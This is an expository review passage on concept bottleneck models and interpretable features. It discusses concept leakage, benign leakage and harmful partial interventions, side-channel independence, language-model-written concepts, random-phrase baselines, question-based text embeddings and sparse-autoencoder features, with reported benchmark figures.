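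With species-wide labels, rounding makes almost no difference to either model. One would expect this if the network recognises the species and fills in that species' pattern of labels, because rounding preserves the pattern.

The bottleneck model's own predictions were also slightly more accurate than those from a weighted sum of its scores, even though its head receives only those scores. The researchers think this may simply be because they trained the head and the weighted sum differently.

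### Shrinking what each feature can see

If concept scores contain information about the whole bird, limiting each score to a small part of the picture should remove some of that information. Saralajew and colleagues built a series of concept models on BagNets, the patch networks of Brendel and Bethge. They trained the models on the species-wide concept labels alone and then, without changing those models, fitted a weighted sum of the scores to predict species.

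| Area that each feature covers | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Going from the whole image to 33-by-33-pixel patches cut species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. The researchers conclude that most of the species information in the scores came from outside the patch. Joint training, which adds the species error back into training, raised species accuracy at this patch size from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

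They also examined how models compute a score, usually by multiplying a list of features by a list of weights. A photograph that produces large feature values can raise many scores at once, whatever concepts it shows. Removing this effect of size from an ordinary bottleneck model left concept accuracy almost unchanged (82.8% before and 81.6% after) but reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the head received a much narrower range of scores.

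The patch experiment doesn't measure leakage exactly. A 9-pixel patch is too small to show the pattern on a wing, so some of the lost accuracy came from concepts the model could no longer recognise. Changing the network may also have altered more than the area each feature covers, and the researchers didn't test every combination of design choices. They point out that the most restricted model, at 43%, was close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support. But the same model reached only 25% when they trained it on the workers' labels, so a range that includes both figures would have to be wide.

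### Reading the wing from the head

Because each score depends on one small patch, Saralajew and colleagues could check where the evidence came from. For each concept that the 33-pixel model correctly found, they compared the highest-scoring patch with the marked position of the body part. The table gives the share of patches close to the correct part.

| Body part | Trained on species-wide labels | Trained on per-image labels |
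|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The model trained on species-wide labels relied mostly on the bird's head, even to predict the colour of its wings. A head is often enough to identify a species, and the species determines the wing labels. Training on the workers' labels reduced this reliance because those labels vary between photographs of the same species. Tails and legs remained a problem, possibly because they are small.

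The researchers also blurred the body part that a concept refers to, using models trained on the species-wide labels. In the embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034, about twice as much as when a random area was blurred. A "yellow wing" score of 0.95, for example, would typically still be about 0.92 after the wing was blurred. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone comparing the scores before and after would see hardly any difference and couldn't explain why the prediction had changed.

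The 33-pixel model's scores responded much more strongly, falling by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, though mainly when the blur covered the head. The two models differ in networks, scales and cropping, so the sizes of their drops aren't comparable.

All of this evidence comes from one dataset, CUB, which has unusually poor concept labels. A hospital where several radiologists labelled each scan separately might get concept scores that describe the scan much better. But CUB is the standard test, and a model's accuracy on it is weak evidence that the accuracy comes from its concepts.

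### The case for letting information leak

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concept models leak and argues that they often should. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If the labels for a set of animals don't include "scales", for example, a model that uses only the labelled concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles. It can be accurate only if other information from the photograph reaches the head. People also care a lot about accuracy, so they may never use a model that excludes this information.

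Leakage is *benign*, on this account, when it meets two conditions. The first is *sufficiency*:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

X is the photograph, C is the set of true concepts, and R is the additional information that the head receives. The formula means that R should supply whatever the photograph can add to the prediction once the concepts are known. The other condition, *localisation*, is that the information about each concept must be in the part of the representation that a correction changes. Otherwise, a person could correct "curved beak" while the old value remained elsewhere in the representation.

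Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss to encourage both. The term measures the error on the species when all the concepts are set to their true values and the additional information is left unchanged, so the head has to learn to use correct concepts. This directly promotes sufficiency. The argument that it also promotes localisation is more speculative. It assumes that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from where it is corrected is simpler than encoding it a second time.

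The main test used CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model's two parts were trained independently, so it had almost no leakage. The other model had 500 unnamed units in addition to the 22 concepts and used the new term.

| | Independent bottleneck | 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUROC | 93.9 | 93.7 |

The leaky model was 26 points more accurate and recognised the concepts about equally well. Corrections improved it too, and after several, it was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected. Without the new term, similar models hardly responded to corrections, so leakage can do the harm its critics describe.

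Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, nearly as many as for two strict models trained from different starting points (4.5). Without the new term, the overlap was only 2.0. This suggests that the leaky model uses the concepts in a similar way, but it doesn't show that the concepts determine most predictions. Hundreds of small weights can outweigh five large ones, as they did in the language network that Wong and colleagues examined. And the 26 extra points must come mostly from the unnamed units, since both models have the same concepts.

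The best argument for benign leakage is that, when the list of concepts is incomplete, the leaky model is right much more often than the strict one, and both can explain a prediction only in terms of the 22 concepts. But the strict model's user knows that each prediction came from those 22 scores, whereas the leaky model's user can't tell whether a particular answer depended on them.

### Corrections that make things worse

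Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, who again include Espinosa Zarlenga, qualify this defence in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They agree that incomplete concepts call for additional information, but they prove that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. They construct cases where localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept increases the error by any chosen amount.

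The head can learn to rely on the network's mistakes. Suppose the network always labels the orange beaks of one species as red. The head learns that a red beak together with a high value for some unnamed unit means that species. If a birdwatcher corrects the beak to orange, the unnamed unit keeps its value, and the head receives a combination absent from its training data, so its answer may be wrong.

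Training with all the concepts set to their true values prepares the head for a person who corrects every concept, but real users would correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues tested this on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the training term from the defence, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the sequences the error rose above its starting level at some point.

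They then added a second term, which samples pairs of states that differ by one correction and penalises the model whenever the correction increases the error:

max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

This reduced the share of harmful sequences to 51.4%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% with either term or neither.

The 91.2% figure makes the harm look worse than it is, because it counts any increase in the average error, however small. The largest increase in a model's sequences averaged only 0.0054. If the error is the usual logarithmic loss, that amounts to lowering the probability given to the right species by about half a percent of its value. The second term reduced the 0.0054 to 0.0004. But these are averages over many photographs, so a correction could still increase the error much more for a particular photograph. Harm was also more common when the concepts left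 more of the task unexplained, which is exactly when leakage is needed, according to the defence.

### Measuring how much goes around the concepts

Even a model that responds well to corrections may depend heavily on information that nobody can read. Debot and Marra measure this dependence for models with a *side channel*, an open path for unnamed information such as the 500 units or the hidden lists of an embedding model. They cut the side channel by replacing its contents with something that doesn't depend on the picture, such as an average over the training data. Their score is the share of pictures for which the prediction stays the same:

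independence score = share of x for which prediction(x) = prediction(x) with the side channel cut

A score of 100% means the side channel never changes an answer. A score of 60% measured on 1,000 test pictures could be off by about 4 points according to the inequality that Debot and Marra use, although they give a margin of 2.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "grey hair". The researchers then penalised disagreement between the predictions with and without the side channel, and could trade accuracy for independence by changing the size of the penalty. Sometimes accuracy fell only slightly. One model used a weighted sum of concepts and unnamed units to predict whether a face was young. The penalty lowered its accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75% and moved most of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such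 as grey hair.

Kalampalikis and colleagues also penalise the side channel and let designers decide in advance which concepts each answer may use. In a set of clothing pictures, for example, "T-shirt" can depend on the concept "tops" but not on "shoes". This prevents some leakage, but someone must know which concepts are relevant.

A side channel can also make up for a head that is too simple. Debot and Marra tested this on a task of adding two handwritten digits, using the digits themselves as concepts, so the concepts contained everything the task needed. With the penalty, models with a neural network as their head learned to ignore the side channel and stayed accurate. Models with a linear head were either accurate and dependent on the side channel or independent of it and inaccurate. A weighted sum can't determine whether the total is 7, because a 3 and a 4 must count as a yes while two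 3s or two 4s must not, the same difficulty as with the ring of pixels. In the accurate linear models, the network computed the combinations of digits and passed them through the side channel, so the head looked readable but depended on units that nobody could read.

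## Can language models and sparse autoencoders supply the meaningful features?

With a more complete list of concepts, a side channel would need to carry less information, but each added concept would require people to label thousands of photographs. Two newer methods avoid this work. In one, a language model writes the concepts as phrases or questions, and a model scores each input on them. In the other, a *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a network's internal activity as a large set of features, which people or programs then name. Both methods usually end in a simple head, so the results again depend on the features.

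### Concepts written by a language model

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built concept models for images in four steps:

1. They asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for the most important features for recognising each category. For a scuba diver, these included a wet suit and flippers.
2. They deleted phrases that were too long, too similar to another phrase, or too similar to the name of a category.
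3. They used CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions, to score how well each phrase fits each training image. They then took an image network and fitted one weighted sum of its features per phrase, so that the sum rises and falls with CLIP's score.
4. They fitted a sparse head that uses 25 to 35 of these concepts per category.

The second step matters because the language model often proposes the answer itself as a feature. Without the filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car", which explain no more than the feature "malignant" did for skin cancer.

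| Dataset | Concepts | Original network | Sparse head, unnamed features | Sparse head, named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Birds (CUB) | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The concept models made about 9% to 21% more errors than the original networks. On three of the five datasets, they were more accurate than an equally sparse head on the network's unnamed features.

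But the concept layer changes less than it seems to. Write h for the network's features, W_c for the weights that turn them into concept scores, and W_F for the weights of the head. Apart from a rescaling of the scores, the model computes

W_F(W_c h) = (W_F W_c)h

which is just a weighted sum of the original features. The label-free model is therefore an ordinary image network with different weights in its last layer, and its accuracy comes from features that the network learned. The concepts restrict those weights and give people words for them. On ImageNet, the sparse head does most of the restricting, since there are 4,505 concepts and only 2,048 features.

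### Why random words can work as well

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested whether the meaning of the phrases matters. They classified the CUB birds with a weighted sum of CLIP's scores, using either attributes that GPT-3 proposed or phrases of one to five random English words. The random phrases were as accurate as GPT-3's attributes when there were 512 of them and nearly as accurate with 256, but their accuracy fell sharply with 64.

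Yan and colleagues suspect that many scores together preserve everything in CLIP's description of the image. CLIP turns both the image and the phrase into lists of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Suppose an image's list had only two numbers, x and y, and two meaningless phrases had the lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The scores would be

s₁ = 0.6x + 0.8y and s₂ = 0.8x − 0.6y

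and a head could recover the original numbers from them:

x = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ and y = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂

The same works for 512 numbers and 512 phrases, as long as no phrase's list is a combination of the others. A head on the scores can then do anything a head on CLIP's own features could. Phrases with similar meanings preserve less of the information in those features, because their lists point in similar directions. When Yan and colleagues used only colours followed by "wings", a large set of these phrases did worse than random words, though a small set did better.

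When a model has hundreds of unrounded concept scores, high accuracy is no evidence that it uses what the concepts mean. The accuracy lost by requiring meaningful features seems to disappear only because the head still has access to the learned features, now labeled as concepts.

A sparse head prevents most of this, because recovering a single number usually takes far more phrases than the 30 or so the head may use per category. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed that limit, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 74.1% on ImageNet and from 43.7% to 48.3% on Places365, almost as high as the original network's. But in the example they show, the ten most important concepts then accounted for almost none of the decision. Fitting the same sparse head to random phrases would show how much of the 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet depends on the phrases' meanings.

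Using fewer phrases also helps. Yan and colleagues searched the attributes GPT-3 generated for a small set that separates the species well, and reached 60.3% on CUB with 32 phrases and 65.2% with 312. But even a few unrounded scores can leak information. The 312 attributes people recorded for each bird gave 47.4%, while CLIP's scores for the same attributes gave 52.6%. Yan and colleagues explain the difference as noise in the human labels, but leakage could also produce it.

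### Questions about a text

A language model can read a passage and answer questions about it. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used such answers to predict brain activity in three people who listened to podcast stories in a scanner. GPT-4 wrote 674 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence describes a physical action. Smaller language models answered them for each stretch of ten words, and a weighted sum of the answers predicted the brain activity.

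The correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged 0.116. This was 5% higher than with features from BERT, an early language network, and 7% lower than with the best features from the larger LLaMA models. For one listener, using 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.136 for the full method. An older readable method, with 985 features based on which words tend to occur together, reached 0.118.

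Using meaningful features does seem to lose little accuracy here, since 29 yes-or-no answers can't reconstruct a network's representation. But the low correlations suggest that much of the scan is noise or has little to do with these features, which favours simple models.

Questions did much worse on a search task. Benara and colleagues tried to find the right document for each query by comparing answers to 2,000 questions, and scored 0.45 on a scale where 1 means the right document always comes first. BM-25, a standard formula that matches words, scored 0.77. Presumably a search often depends on a particular name or term that no general question covers.

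In *CHiLL* (McInerney, Young and colleagues, 2023), the language model Flan-T5 answered questions about patients' notes, and a logistic regression made predictions from the answers. For sorting chest X-ray reports into 12 categories, a radiologist wrote the questions, including whether the outline of the heart looks normal. For three other tasks, such as predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days, the questions covered the ten most common diagnosis codes, and some versions added two general questions.

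These models were less accurate than both BERT and a weighted sum of 30,000 word scores, mainly because a dozen questions leave out much of what is in a patient's notes. The accuracy lost to incomplete features therefore remained, and anyone could see it. The language model's answers were a smaller problem, since they predicted about as well as the hospital's own codes on two of the three tasks that used diagnosis codes. The X-ray task also unusually favoured word counts, because the reports often state the category outright.

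McInerney and colleagues mostly used the probability that Flan-T5 gave to "yes" as the feature. Rounding the probabilities to a plain yes or no lowered AUROC by 2 to 9 points. Some of the lost information was legitimate, since a note may only hint at heart failure. Flan-T5 received no training on the outcomes, so it couldn't have learned to encode them in its answers, as a jointly trained concept model can. But the probability for "chronic illness" might still rise whenever a note sounds grave, and a reader who sees a probability of 0.7 can't tell why Flan-T5 gave it.

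Asking a language model thousands of questions about every text takes a lot of compute, so researchers often train a model that needs less compute to predict the answers. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) predict the answers to up to 13,914 questions from an ordinary text embedding. This brings back the random-word problem, because thousands of answers can still describe an embedding quite closely, even though rounding each one to yes or no removes some detail.

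The model also performed best when it counted an answer as "yes" from a probability of only 0.3. Oda and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the model may answer "yes" where a person would say no. To make the results easier to read, they summarize groups of specific questions with a more general one, though the model still compares texts by the specific questions. For most pairs of levels, a language model judged that over two thirds of the specific questions implied the general one.

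### What a sparse autoencoder does

Nobody has to propose concepts in advance for a sparse autoencoder. Units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, as one did to dining tables and Greek-style buildings. The autoencoder rewrites the activations h of a layer as a new set of features z, usually more numerous than the units, in the hope that each will respond to only one thing:

z = ReLU(Mh + b)

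loss = ‖h − Mᵀz‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The autoencoder learns the constants M and b, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first part of the loss is the error in reconstructing h from the features. The second penalises the features for being active, so that most of them are zero for any given input. A larger α makes fewer features active and the reconstruction worse. Neither part measures whether a person would recognise what the features represent, so they may or may not be meaningful.

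Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) applied this to tabular data in *XNNTAB*. They trained an ordinary neural network, fitted a sparse autoencoder to its last hidden layer, and retrained the head on the reconstruction. The decoder and the head are both weighted sums, so together they make the prediction a single weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. The scores below are F1 averaged over the categories. XGBoost is a boosted-tree program.

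| Table | XGBoost | Neural network | XNNTab | Better of logistic regression and decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| Churn | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.735 |
| Credit | 0.716 | 0.693 | 0.700 | 0.701 |
| Spam | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.921 |
| Forest cover | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.844 |
| Gestures | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.634 | 0.448 |
| Cars | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.932 |

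XNNTab never differs from its own network by more than 0.008, which shows that its autoencoder lost little information. Elhadri and colleagues take this as evidence that XNNTab makes the network interpretable with very little loss of performance. But the autoencoder is trained to reproduce the network's last layer, and a head on a good reproduction will predict about as well as a head on the original. As with random words, this would be true even if none of the features meant anything.

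To interpret XNNTab, people rely on the rules that Elhadri and colleagues attach to its features afterwards. For each feature, a program looks for a short rule that describes the training rows where the feature is most active. On Adult, a table of census records, one feature has the rule "female, aged 18 or under, and working at most 24 hours a week", but this covers only 24% of the rows that strongly activate the feature. The model also uses some features that have no rule. Three other features have almost the same rule (unmarried, with limited education, and below an age limit of about 38, 35 or 32), so the weight on any one of them means little on its own.

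The features aren't very sparse either. On the forest table, 115 of the 175 are active in an average decision, so a reader would have to go through up to 115 rules to follow it.

XNNTab has what Debot and Marra call *functional* interpretability (people can follow its head) but only some *representation* interpretability (people can understand its features), because its rules describe the features incompletely. To measure how much of XNNTab's accuracy depends on what the rules leave out, one could replace every feature with its rule, refit the head and see how far accuracy falls. The refitted model would be readable if it used few enough rules.

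The columns of these tables were already mostly meaningful, so XNNTab tries to avoid the head cost rather than a feature cost. It computes new features and then translates them back into the columns. The readable models in the comparison don't include an additive model such as EBM, and the decision trees could be up to 20 levels deep. A tree that deep is hardly readable.

### Choosing a few features from thousands

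Newer work on images and text starts with thousands of autoencoder features and keeps only the useful ones. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) first trains a black-box head on a frozen network, then builds a readable head one feature at a time. In each round, it looks for inputs where the two heads differ most, finds the parts of those inputs that only the black box relies on, and adds the feature that best accounts for the difference. One round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped the model recognise chainsaws.

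Across six image datasets, the readable heads used 145 features on average and were 0.4 points less accurate than the black boxes. On news articles and medical abstracts, about 94 and 100 features, respectively, were enough to come within 0.2 points. On skin lesions, which were harder, the model needed 135 features to reach 90% of its final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

Both heads use features from the same frozen network, as in Wong and colleagues' work, so the small gap doesn't measure how much accuracy would be lost by using human-supplied features. Which features are selected may also matter little. When Stammer and colleagues picked features at random, the heads were only 2.1 points less accurate than the black boxes, with 231 features on average. Because the method copies a black box, it will also copy any shortcut the black box has learned, though a shortcut should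 be easier to notice among 145 features than among thousands.

For the two text datasets, a test measured how well the features can be described in words. One language model wrote a description of each feature from the documents that activated it most, and another used only that description to predict how active the feature would be on new documents. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.47 for news and 0.53 for medical abstracts. A correlation of 0.5 means the description accounts for about a quarter of the variation in a feature's activity. The rest may be noise, or it may be information that affects the interpretable model's predictions but is missing from the description.

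For images, Stammer and colleagues used an automated program to test a proposed name for a feature by editing or generating pictures, for instance changing an object's colour while keeping its shape. This is a better test than looking at the images that activate the feature most. The researchers say someone still has to verify the names the program produces.

### Checking the answers against people

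Defenders of both methods can again reply that checking a feature's value is enough, as with a blood pressure reading. This reply works better for questions put to a language model than for autoencoder features. A question has a right answer that doesn't depend on the model, so if Flan-T5 answers that a patient has no chronic illness and her doctor knows she has diabetes, the doctor can correct the answer. The name of an autoencoder feature is only a guess about what the feature responds to. If a feature named "capital gain above 34,569" is active for someone with no capital gain, the name is wrong, and there is no correct value to substitute.

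Label-free concepts also have meanings that people can check. For one ImageNet photograph, the model scored "a hat" at 2.70 and predicted a poke bonnet, which is a kind of hat. Setting that score to zero changed the prediction to "strainer", the correct label.

Oikarinen and colleagues asked online workers to rate all 4,505 ImageNet concepts. Three workers saw the ten images that scored highest on each concept and judged whether its name described them. They said the name fit in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for units of the original network with machine-written names, so training the features to match phrases improved the result by only 11 points. Four of the researchers also rated a sample without knowing which model each feature came from, and they were stricter than the workers about both kinds of feature.

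These ratings also cover only the images where a concept's score is highest, but the head uses low scores too. For example, the absence of "a rosy breast" made one model more confident that a bird was a red-headed woodpecker. To check low scores as well, people would have to judge randomly chosen images.

The checks on text are more direct but smaller. A radiologist working with McInerney and colleagues labelled 50 reports for 105 features, and Flan-T5's probabilities generally ranked the reports well against those labels. Some features occurred in none of the 50 reports, so those could not be tested. The features' names also helped to reveal a probable fault. In the readmission model, hardened coronary arteries had one of the largest weights when Flan-T5 supplied the answers but not when the hospital's codes did. McInerney and colleagues suspect that Flan-T5 got some of the answers wrong.

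Benara and colleagues tested their language models on 54 sets of yes-or-no questions with known answers. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance on some sets. The models incorrectly labeled most texts from chemistry and other quantitative fields as being about mathematics research. Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes.

The language model's answers need to be checked separately, because accurate predictions don't show that the answers are right. To save computing time, Benara and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the answers, and it gave a different answer 11.5% of the time. With 29 questions, that would be about three different answers per passage, but the predictions' correlation with brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111.

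The time this checking takes depends on the number of features. At ten seconds per answer, one person could check 29 questions on 100 passages in about eight hours, but checking 13,914 questions, the number in Oda and colleagues' study, would take nearly 4,000 hours. Oda and colleagues examined only a sample by hand and say that the questions need a fuller human evaluation.
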